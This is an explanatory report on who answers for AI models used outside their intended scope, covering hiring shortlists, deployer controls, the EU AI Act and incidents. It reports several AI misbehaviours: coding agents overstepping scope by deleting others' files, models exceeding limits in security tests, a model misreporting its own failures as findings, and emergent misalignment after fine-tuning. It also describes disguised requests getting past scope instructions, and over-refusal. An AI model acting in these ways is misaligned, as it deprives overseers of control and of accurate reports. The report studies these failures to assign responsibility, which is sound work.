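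Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, focus more on what each party should be able to show when asked. They reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and arranged the results in four layers: where the model came from, the application built on it, human oversight, and governance and redress. A model provider would produce its model card and test reports, an application developer its logs and design decisions, and a professional who reviews the output a signed record of the review. The deploying organisation would produce its policies, allocation of roles and audit trail. Regulators and the people affected are the forums, in Bovens's sense.

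An auditor who asked the hiring company for these records would soon find that nobody had signed off a review and that nobody's role covered AI shortlists. The scheme is therefore useful, but only once somebody has realised that the office assistant is doing hiring work. Chaturvedi and colleagues also found that studies often call for human oversight without saying who should review the output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. They present the framework as a synthesis that nobody has yet validated, and they rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality. They also wrongly state that the EU's high-risk duties apply from August 2026, when the EU had already postponed them.

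### Four tests for choosing who answers

Both schemes are better at sorting out people who made a decision than at finding someone to answer for a use that nobody decided on. Four questions help with that, and can also be put to any proposal for an owner, a steward or a liable party:

- Control: could this party have prevented the use, or changed how it turned out?
- Knowledge: did it know about the use and its risks, or could it have found out with reasonable effort?
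- Benefit: did it gain from the use?
- Repair: can it put things right, or pay?

The questions about control and knowledge come from Matthias's conditions, but here a party can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. Benefit and repair matter because somebody has to bear the loss even when blame is hard to assign. Cooper and colleagues observe that civil law often places responsibility on whoever could have intervened or has benefited. It seems unfair for a company to benefit from the time it saves while the applicants it wrongly rejects bear the losses.

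A party should have to answer only if it had some control or knowledge. Benefiting or being able to repair the harm isn't enough, since the candidate who got the interview instead also benefited, and a wealthy stranger could afford the compensation. Once a party meets that condition, these factors help to decide how much it owes and who should pay first.

Suppose that the recruiters have a manager who knew they used the assistant but never asked what for. The four parties then compare as follows:

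| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Over the model and its safeguards, but not the shortlist | Knows its test results and can learn that customers use it for hiring | Licence fees | Can improve the assistant for every customer, and can pay |
| Company | Over who has the assistant and how hiring works | Could have found out by asking | Cheaper, faster hiring | Can reconsider the applicant and compensate her |
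| HR manager | Over the team's methods | Could have found out in one conversation | A quicker team | Can stop the practice, but can't realistically pay |
| Recruiter | Over her request and how many applications she reads | Knows the use, but not how often the ranking is wrong | A free afternoon | Can reread the applications, but can't realistically pay |

The company does well on all four tests, so it should answer to the applicant. The provider is less responsible for this rejection than for how it tested and described the assistant. It would bear more responsibility if it had advertised the assistant for recruitment or kept quiet about poor results. It is also the only party that can correct a fault in the model for applicants to other companies.

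Inside the company, the HR manager is better placed than the recruiter to answer for how the team makes its shortlists, because she could have discovered the practice and stopped it the same day. But if the company never told her that checking software was part of her job, she has a partial excuse, and her superiors have more to answer for.

The recruiter owes her manager a truthful account of what she did, and probably not much more. If the company had banned the practice and she had hidden it, she would have far more to answer for, though the applicant would still do better to claim against the company.

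## Who can control a model's behaviour outside its scope

Some control over a model is one condition for having to answer for it, so it matters how much control the provider and the deployer really have. Each has several ways to keep a model out of a domain, or to make it behave better there. In the hiring case they would look like this:

| Means | Who has it | What it could do about the shortlists | Main weakness |
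|---|---|---|---|
| Training and refusals | Provider | Make the assistant more cautious about ranking people | Affects every customer, including those who have tested it for hiring |
| Account enforcement | Provider | Suspend the company's account | Needs a breach of the usage policy, and somebody to notice it |
| Documentation | Provider | Warn that nobody has tested the assistant on applicants | Somebody has to read it |
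| System instructions | Deployer | Tell the assistant not to rank applicants | Models don't always obey |
| Topic filter | Deployer | Block requests to rank applicants | Struggles with closely related tasks |
| Access limits | Deployer | Withhold licences from the recruiters | Staff can use personal accounts |
| Testing on its own cases | Deployer | Compare the rankings with the recruiters' own judgement | Goes out of date when the model changes |
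| Monitoring | Both | Reveal that recruiters are ranking applicants | Somebody has to look |

Most of these do nothing about hiring until somebody has thought of hiring.

### What providers can do

Training is the provider's most powerful tool, because its effects go with the model to every customer. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, to reason about the company's safety policies when a request might be unsafe. This training suits requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, but it helps less with the recruiters' request, which looks harmless and which the usage policy may allow. A model that refused to discuss job applicants at all would frustrate companies that had tested it properly for that work.

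Suspending an account is much less precise, because it would take the assistant away from the accountants as well as the recruiters. It also does nothing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone overnight, but it can't update or withdraw a copy of gpt-oss that a company downloaded last year. A provider can therefore have a lot of control over one of its models and almost none over another.

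Providers can also withdraw a model while they work on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before this internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Hardly any deployer could have done all that. But OpenAI was also the deployer here, so its own staff saw the failures. It would have found it harder to learn of the same failures at a customer's office.

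### What deployers can do

A deployer usually can't retrain the model, but it can control the model's behaviour in other ways. The simplest is to write system instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and which set out its role and limits. The deployer can also add a topic filter, a separate check on each request before the main model answers.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes two controls that the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, uses at its help desk for scientists. A quick call to a language model first filters out off-topic messages, such as sales pitches and job applications, and lets through questions about depositing a structure or about data formats. The main model is then instructed to admit when the archive's documents don't contain the answer and to direct the user elsewhere.

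The purpose of such a help desk is fairly easy to define, but the hiring company bought its assistant for documents of every kind, which includes CVs. A filter that blocked everything to do with recruitment would also stop HR staff from using the assistant to tidy up a job advertisement. One that blocked only ranking would have to distinguish "summarise these applications" from "summarise these applications, strongest first".

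Limits on access are cruder, but they don't depend on the model following instructions. The company could give the recruiters no licences, though they would then lose a useful tool for their other work. If it instead kept the assistant out of the software that holds applications, people could still paste applications into the assistant.

The company could run the assistant on last year's applications to see whether it gives high rankings to the people who were hired. No provider could tell the company this. The test would only show agreement with the company's past choices, which may have been poor. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends that companies test specifically for out-of-scope advice. In one of its examples, a user asks for a diagnosis from an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant only to answer questions about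 the software. The assistant should decline even if its answer would have been right. Zhou also warns that a provider's new model version can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the deployer's code. A deployer that tests only once, at purchase, may soon be relying on results for a different model.

### What each party can see

The provider can see broadly what its customers use the assistant for, if its contracts and privacy settings allow. It also knows how it trained the model and which tests the model failed. But it doesn't see whether a recruiter read the applications at the bottom of the list, or whether the rejected applicant was any good.

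The company can see both of those things. It may also be able to log what its staff type, depending on the product and privacy law. It can't know how the model was trained, or that the same fault has turned up at twenty other companies, unless the provider tells it.

The model's internal activity may also show when a request is out of scope. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) recorded which internal features became active as two small open-weight models processed text from a permitted domain, then flagged text that produced an unusual pattern. The method needs no examples of forbidden requests, which is useful because nobody can list them all. The task was much harder when permitted and forbidden texts came from the same collection and differed only in subject. With the smaller model, results fell sharply on a set of 150 narrowly defined requests,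 many of which activated much the same features. Summarising applications and ranking them would probably be hard to tell apart too. Only a provider, or a deployer running an open-weight model, has the access needed to try this method.

### How well instructions keep a model to its job

A deployer relies heavily on written instructions, so its control depends on whether models follow them. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models from six families, using instructions for 21 assistants with one job each, such as an HR helper, a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions set out what the assistant should handle and what it should refuse, with examples and a stock reply for anything else.

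Each assistant received 50 on-topic requests and 3,351 off-topic questions in each of three languages (English, Chinese and Hindi). The off-topic questions came from a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and each assistant also received disguised versions of them. These questions were harmless, so the test measured whether a model stayed within its scope, not whether it would help with something dangerous.

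Lei and colleagues report that models on average failed to detect 12.24% of plain off-topic requests and 70.72% of disguised ones. Their detailed results show that the first figure is the English average for only three of the 20 models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The second is the percentage-point drop in those three models' average refusal rate when the requests were disguised, from 87.76% to 17.04%, which means they missed about 83% of disguised requests. Across the 12 models in the main comparison, two from each family, the English averages are about 30% of plain requests missed and 74% of disguised ones, so the 12.24% figure considerably understates how often these models missed plain requests.

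The study combines its results into one score for each model. If *A* is the percentage of proper requests that the model accepts, and *R* is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic requests, then:

Score = 2 × *A* × *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of proper requests. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic requests and 28.70% of disguised ones, so *R* is (99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2 = 64.01. The score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

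The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low, so a model that refused everything or answered everything would score zero. But *R* averages two very different abilities, and Qwen got a respectable score even though it was poor at one of them, because it was almost perfect at the other. Which ability matters depends on who is asking. A recruiter sees nothing wrong with her request, so she doesn't disguise it, but a shop with a chatbot on its public website has to expect people to try to trick it.

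A short reminder after each request, telling the model to go back to its original instructions, improved Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.92 to 94.99 and Qwen-3 30B's from 65.10 to 91.86. The same reminder lowered Gemma-3 27B's score from 63.92 to 51.19, because the model began refusing most in-scope requests as well. A deployer therefore can't assume that a fix that worked on one model will work on another.

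The best closed models, which customers can use only through the provider, did well without the reminder. In English, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.45 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.09. GPT-5 scored 89.04 and let through more than a third of the disguised requests. Smaller models from the same companies did worse, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.90% of plain off-topic requests. The instructions came from the deployer in every case, but whether they worked depended mostly on how the provider had trained the model. A deployer that picks a cheaper model may therefore unknowingly give up control.

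A single failure can also weaken a model's later refusals. As the HR helper, Llama-3.3 70B initially refused 99.60% of plain off-topic requests. After answering one disguised request, it refused only 52.99% of the plain ones that followed. Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B hardly changed on plain requests but became much worse at refusing disguised ones. A deployer whose monitoring caught the first failure could limit the damage by ending the conversation there.

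### Newer agents and unstated rules

The models in *OffTopicEval* are more than a year old. Research from 2026 on agents suggests that many failures to stay in scope begin with people who never stated the scope. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each has a checker, a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user needn't confirm every one. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

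In 128 tasks of this kind, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions the agents proposed. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

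Using a more capable model as the checker did not reliably help. It approved slightly more of the bad actions in Codex and Qwen Code. It approved far fewer in Claude Code, but only because it declined to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

These tasks were about which files and services an agent may touch, not about fields such as hiring or medicine. But an unscoped domain is much like them, because staff and software have to guess at a boundary that nobody has stated. Writing the rule down took little effort and worked better than buying a stronger model, and only the person giving the task could write it.

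A written rule isn't always enough to keep a model within its limits. *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports that models helping with authorised security tests sometimes went outside limits that people had set at the start, and that one treated a person's later choice as permission to do so.

### Good at one task, poor at the next

The assistant's excellent work on contracts would be a poor reason for the company to decide that hiring needs no special controls, because a model's success rate can vary enormously even within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents performed on the company's own research work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The figure was 25% for writing the code that runs models for users, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds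 Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two kinds of task may not be equally hard for a person, and researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. Still, a manager who had seen the agents only monitor training runs would have greatly overestimated their success at writing this code.

High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee that a model will do a particular job well either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

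An earlier round with older models suggests that the trouble lies in tasks that call for judgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did worse at these open-ended tasks than at clearly defined ones, such as coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who didn't check the settings could easily have believed it. Choosing whom to interview also calls for judgement, and the recruiters' rankings looked sensible too.

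Epoch now partly automates the making of basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch had tested the model on that job against its own standard, and it didn't conclude that the model could take over the rest of its graphic design.

### Training for one task can change another

Some customers not only give a model instructions but also fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts in the house style. One would expect this to change how the model writes contracts and very little else.

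In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that the effects can spread much further. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the researchers judged about 20% of its answers misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When the researchers changed the training requests so that users asked for the flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code as well as how to write it.

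Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and still disagree about its cause and how much it matters outside the laboratory. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate shifts substantially with the judge and the threshold. Researchers can evidently produce the effect on purpose in many models, but these results don't establish how likely a company is to produce it by accident when training a model on ordinary contracts.

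*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage also varied from one test question to another, so a short check could easily miss it.

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning may be preventable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing a particular pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none and made the answers more coherent. This method requires access to the model's internals during training, which a customer using a provider's fine-tuning service would not normally have.

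Fine-tuning therefore gives a customer more power over a model than it may be able to supervise. The provider tested the original, and the customer will naturally test the fine-tuned version on contracts, the work it was trained for. If recruiters in the same company use that version to rank applicants, neither set of tests covers that use. Whoever fine-tunes a model should at least repeat the tests for every job the model does, whether or not the change also makes them its provider in law.

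### How much control each party has

The provider arguably controls how its model behaves by default and how reliably it follows a customer's instructions. Deployers can't fix a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a provider that sells such a model as suitable for narrow, supervised jobs should answer for that failure. The provider has much less control over any single use, especially of an open-weight model. It also can't block the model's use in a whole field without blocking customers who use it carefully there.

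The deployer controls whether the model is used for a task and is best placed to find out how well it performs. Clear instructions will probably stop a good recent model from answering most ordinary off-topic requests, though they won't stop every determined attempt to get round them. The company in the hiring case had this control but didn't use it.

A deployer has less control if the product it uses has no activity logs and no way to change the instructions, as may be true of a cheap subscription at a small firm. It also has less control over an agent that moves into another domain partway through a task, because the deployer may learn of the problem only after the agent has acted. In both cases, more of the control lies with the product's designer, who decided what customers could see and when the agent had to stop and ask.

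## What surveys and incidents show about ownership inside organisations

The HR manager in the hiring case could have stopped the AI shortlists in a day, but only if she thought that checking her team's software was part of her job. It is hard to find out how many real managers think so, because surveys of "AI governance" variously cover whether an organisation has a written policy on AI, a senior executive in charge of AI in general, or someone who answers for each use of it.

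The hiring company could have had an AI policy and an executive responsible for AI and still missed the problem. A policy that asks staff to use AI responsibly wouldn't have stopped a recruiter who thought she was doing so, and the executive might not have known how HR makes its shortlists.

### Policies, executives and owners

Some of the most detailed figures come from British finance, where firms are used to telling regulators who is responsible for what. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 82% had a framework, principles or guidelines for it, and 84% had someone accountable for the framework.

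The survey also asked firms who was accountable for particular uses of AI and their outputs. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 72% named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named the business staff who use it. On average, firms named nearly two of these three groups, and most reported at least three accountable people or bodies when others were included.

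Sharing the job isn't necessarily a problem, since developers could answer for whether a model works and managers for what their staff do with it. But the percentages would be the same if each group assumed that another was doing the checking. "Executive leadership" may not mean a particular person. The large UK banks in the survey had a median of 39 uses of AI each, and an executive could be formally accountable for all of them without knowing much about any.

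The two regulators published a new edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version. Of those 105, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about half reported reviewing them periodically. Eighty percent had deployed AI agents, so roughly 30% or more must have agents without reporting continuous monitoring.

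The law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) that taking part in the survey was voluntary. Firms with good governance may have been keener to describe it, in which case the results make governance look better than it is.

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, sent formal notices to 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, and later met 12 of them. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and that the firms had running or in development in December 2023. Some firms had people accountable for individual models or business units but no senior executive accountable for AI overall. The firms with the most mature arrangements had clear organisation-wide ownership, including an AI committee or council. But some committees met infrequently and had a poorly defined mandate.

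A firm can therefore have owners for its models but nobody in charge at the top, or the reverse. However, most of the uses ASIC examined, such as scoring loan applications, relied on well-understood statistical techniques. It is fairly easy to put someone in charge of a model with one job, but a general assistant could need a different owner in every department.

In late 2025, APRA, which oversees the financial soundness of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a selection of the largest, all of which were adopting AI (APRA, 2026). It found that most recognised that its existing standards applied to AI, but "few have operationalised governance in practice". APRA doesn't state how many firms it examined or how many it meant by "few". In its letter to the industry, it reported that firms lacked adequate monitoring of models after deployment and proper ways to manage changes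 to them or retire them, among other things. Many boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries to learn about the risks.

Outside finance, the evidence is less specific. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for its 2025 report on the profession. Of those surveyed, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, and the share was almost 90% among organisations that used AI. "Working on" could mean anything from drafting a policy to checking every use. The figure is also probably too high for employers in general, because people whose job is governance are more likely to work for organisations that take it seriously.

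### Uses missing from the list

An organisation has to know how it uses AI before it can put someone in charge of each use. A 2020 presidential order required American federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 23 agencies. Twenty had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of those had given complete information about every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors.

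The agencies have since appointed chief AI officers, after a White House memorandum of March 2024 told each of them to do so within 60 days. At 11 agencies that the GAO examined for a July 2025 report, the number of listed uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Chief AI officers at these agencies would have had to keep up with a fast-growing list that may have been incomplete from the start.

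Some Australian firms had similar trouble. ASIC had to give several of them extra time to list their uses of AI, and suspected that some had no inventory or had spread it over several registers. One firm required every model to be on a central register, but found unregistered models while answering ASIC's questions.

A complete list of a company's AI systems could still leave out the recruiters' use of the office assistant to shortlist applicants. The assistant would appear once, probably with the IT department as its owner and "emails, documents and meeting notes" as its purpose. APRA's expectation that firms list their uses of AI as well as their tools is better, but somebody would still have to add the shortlists, and the recruiters may not have realised that ranking applicants counted as a new use.

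### Staff who use AI without approval

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as by putting company information into public tools. Only about two in five said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

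That last figure is far below the 94% of British financial firms that report having a policy. Both figures could be right, since finance is more heavily regulated than most work and the British survey is newer. A firm may also have a policy that its staff have never seen.

Self-reports like these can be wrong in either direction. Some people won't admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey, and others may not know the rules well enough to tell. The answers are good evidence that the practice is common, but they don't show how much of the work is risky.

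Software logs don't rely on workers to report their AI use honestly. In 2024 Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data leaks, analysed the activity of about 3 million workers. Almost three quarters of their ChatGPT use at work went through accounts that didn't belong to the employer. About half of the HR records they put into AI tools also went through such accounts. Cyberhaven profits when employers worry about this, and its customers may not be typical. The figures are also more than two years old, and many employers have since bought licences.

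Neither kind of evidence would have identified the recruiters. They used an account their employer had given them, so Cyberhaven's measure would have counted them as approved users. If a researcher had asked whether they broke company policy, they could truthfully have said no. Counts of personal accounts help find data leaks, but people can use a model in an unscoped domain just as easily through an approved account.

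APRA describes something closer to the hiring case. It found staff using their employers' own AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, firms relied mainly on instructions to staff or on detecting misuse afterwards, and had no technical restrictions to prevent it. APRA gives no count here either, but it examined the firms itself and didn't depend on employees to report their own misuse.

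### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on MyCity, its website for public services. Microsoft supplied the underlying AI service. The city advertised the chatbot as a source of trusted information for business owners, including information on how to comply with regulations and avoid fines.

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York. The page carried a warning about mistakes, but when a reporter asked whether the chatbot could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

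People were using the chatbot for its intended purpose. The city had declared legal compliance to be in scope but evidently hadn't tested the answers well enough. It was also clear who was in charge, because the city's Office of Technology and Innovation ran the chatbot and the mayor, Eric Adams, defended it in public. He admitted it was wrong in some areas and said the city would fix it.

The city strengthened the warnings and left the chatbot online. Days later it was still giving Associated Press reporters bad answers, including that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to save money. For almost two years, the city could have withdrawn the chatbot and had good evidence that it was unreliable.

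### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

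A corrected version released in October disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used GPT-4o to help check whether the system's code matched the rules it was meant to apply. The department held the licence for the tool and hosted it. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the review's findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

The disclosed use was technical, but the errors Rudge found were in the references and the legal discussion. Deloitte didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused them. If AI did cause them, a model brought in to compare code with rules was also used for legal research, much as the recruiters' assistant moved from documents to applicants. The department controlled access to the tool, Deloitte's staff chose what to do with it, and Deloitte was responsible for checking the report before delivering it.

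Deloitte answered to its client because the contract let the department withhold or reclaim payment. The welfare recipients whom the review concerned had no such power over Deloitte. Neither Deloitte nor the department found the errors before publication, although the department had the finished report and could have checked the references.

### A football match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from an away match against Aston Villa. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose evidence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

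The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told a parliamentary committee that the force didn't use AI. He blamed the mistake on social media scraping and later on a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot and that he had only just found out. Someone had used this general assistant to gather evidence for a public safety decision, and Guildford can't have approved that use because he didn't know about it.

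The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that month that she had lost confidence in him, and he retired two days later. Copilot's error was only a small part of the reason he left. The police inspectorate had found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, and concluded that the force had looked for material to support a ban it already favoured.

Even so, the case shows how little a senior executive may know. Guildford was plainly the person who had to answer for the force, and he had prepared for questions about this mistake. He still gave Parliament the wrong explanation, apparently because nobody had told him the right one.

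### Did anyone own the behaviour?

In all three incidents, somebody could be made to answer. New York's owner had enough power and information to act but decided to keep an unreliable product running, so naming an owner would have done little there. Deloitte and the department each controlled part of the work. The chief constable had the power to stop his officers using Copilot in this way but lacked the information.

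Lack of information also seems to be the most common problem in the surveys. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. Only 34% said they understood it completely.

ASIC describes a lender that used an AI model to help decide who got credit. About ten months after the lender started using the model, an internal report to a senior committee called it a "black box" and said nobody could explain how its variables affected an applicant's score. The lender kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one.

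ASIC also contrasts how two firms handled problems with models that predict whether borrowers will default. At one, the vendor whose platform the model was built on recalibrated the scores, and the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". At the other, weekly monitoring picked up unexpected scores, and staff traced the cause, checked whether any customers had been harmed and found that none had.

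The evidence that some uses have no owner is weaker, partly because such cases are hard to find. A journalist tested the New York chatbot, an academic read Deloitte's footnotes, and MPs questioned the chief constable, but no outsider sees a recruiter's shortlist. Regulators have found unlisted models and unapproved uses in banks and insurers, which suggests that ownerless uses are fairly common even in firms with more practice than most employers at assigning responsibility. How common they are elsewhere is unknown.

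## How the EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer

The EU AI Act gives duties to organisations and leaves them to decide which employees carry them out. A regulator looking into the hiring company's shortlists would need to establish whether the company was the provider or only the deployer of the system that made them, but not which manager was in charge of them. A provider has many more duties than a deployer, and a deployer can become a provider without meaning to.

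Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, apply from 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model providers already apply.

### What a model's provider must disclose

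Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write documentation for firms that want to build the model into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on these duties, the provider must supply this documentation without waiting for a request. It covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, the kinds of input and output the model handles, what a firm needs in order to integrate it, and where the training data came from.

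This documentation should help those firms understand what the model can and can't do. But the Commission's list doesn't include test results for particular domains, so a provider could probably comply without checking how its model ranks job applicants. Article 53 also doesn't entitle a company that buys a finished assistant to the documentation, because it is meant for firms that build systems. In the hiring case, one firm made both the model and the assistant, so it would be supplying the documentation to itself.

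The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models may not have to supply the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk that could significantly affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

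Providers of these models must also assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of a voluntary code on who does this inside the firm. Providers that follow the code must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The risk owner is responsible for dangers on a European scale, which are very unlikely to include one company's shortlists.

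### What each party owes for a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system has to do much more than the deployer. The provider's duties under Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, include a conformity assessment, a check of the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Those requirements include technical documentation that states how accurate the system is for the groups of people it is meant for, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties.

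| | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assesses, documents and registers the system, and writes its instructions | Assigns competent people to oversee it, and tells workers and their representatives if the system will affect them |
| Data | Answers for the quality of the training data | Makes sure that what it feeds in is relevant and representative, as far as it controls this |
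| During use | Collects evidence of how the system performs | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Reports serious incidents, investigates them and corrects the fault | Tells the provider and the authorities, and stops using a system that may present a risk |

A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that it is using the system. That notice would have given the rejected applicant a reason to ask questions.

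However, many of the deployer's duties depend on the provider having written instructions for the use in question. The deployer must follow those instructions and use them to monitor the system. An assistant sold for emails and meeting notes has no instructions for choosing applicants, so even a conscientious recruiter would have none to follow.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer currently takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Under Article 25(1)(c), it also takes them on if it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, and the change makes the system high-risk.

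Suppose that the office assistant's provider had consistently limited it to emails and meeting notes, and the company's HR director then decided to use it to rank job applicants. The company would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to carry out the conformity assessment and measure the system's accuracy, and it would also have the deployer's duties because it would still be using the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the change of purpose matters rather than any technical change, so the company would become the provider even if it had not altered any code.

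CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote this paper and the one on information sharing. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the series or commented on it, but the views are his own.

The rule makes sense when an HR director deliberately chooses to use a general assistant for hiring. Without the rule, a company could buy such an assistant to avoid the cost of a properly assessed hiring tool. But the rule also requires the company to document a model whose inner workings it can't inspect.

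Changes to a dedicated hiring tool are easier to identify. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that its provider has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes would probably be a substantial modification. CERRE is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the tool for every vacancy or lowering the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. A general assistant usually has no earlier assessment to compare the new use with, so even a large change can be hard to identify.

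### What the first provider must hand over

Once the company becomes the provider, the firm that sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it remains the provider for its other customers. Under Article 25(2), the firm must cooperate closely with the company and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply.

An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm COBALT, specifies what this help includes. The first provider must give the company enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, as well as targeted access for testing and validation. It must also disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. For example, if it knew that the assistant tends to favour whichever CV comes first, it would have to tell the company. These duties are subject to the protection of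 trade secrets.

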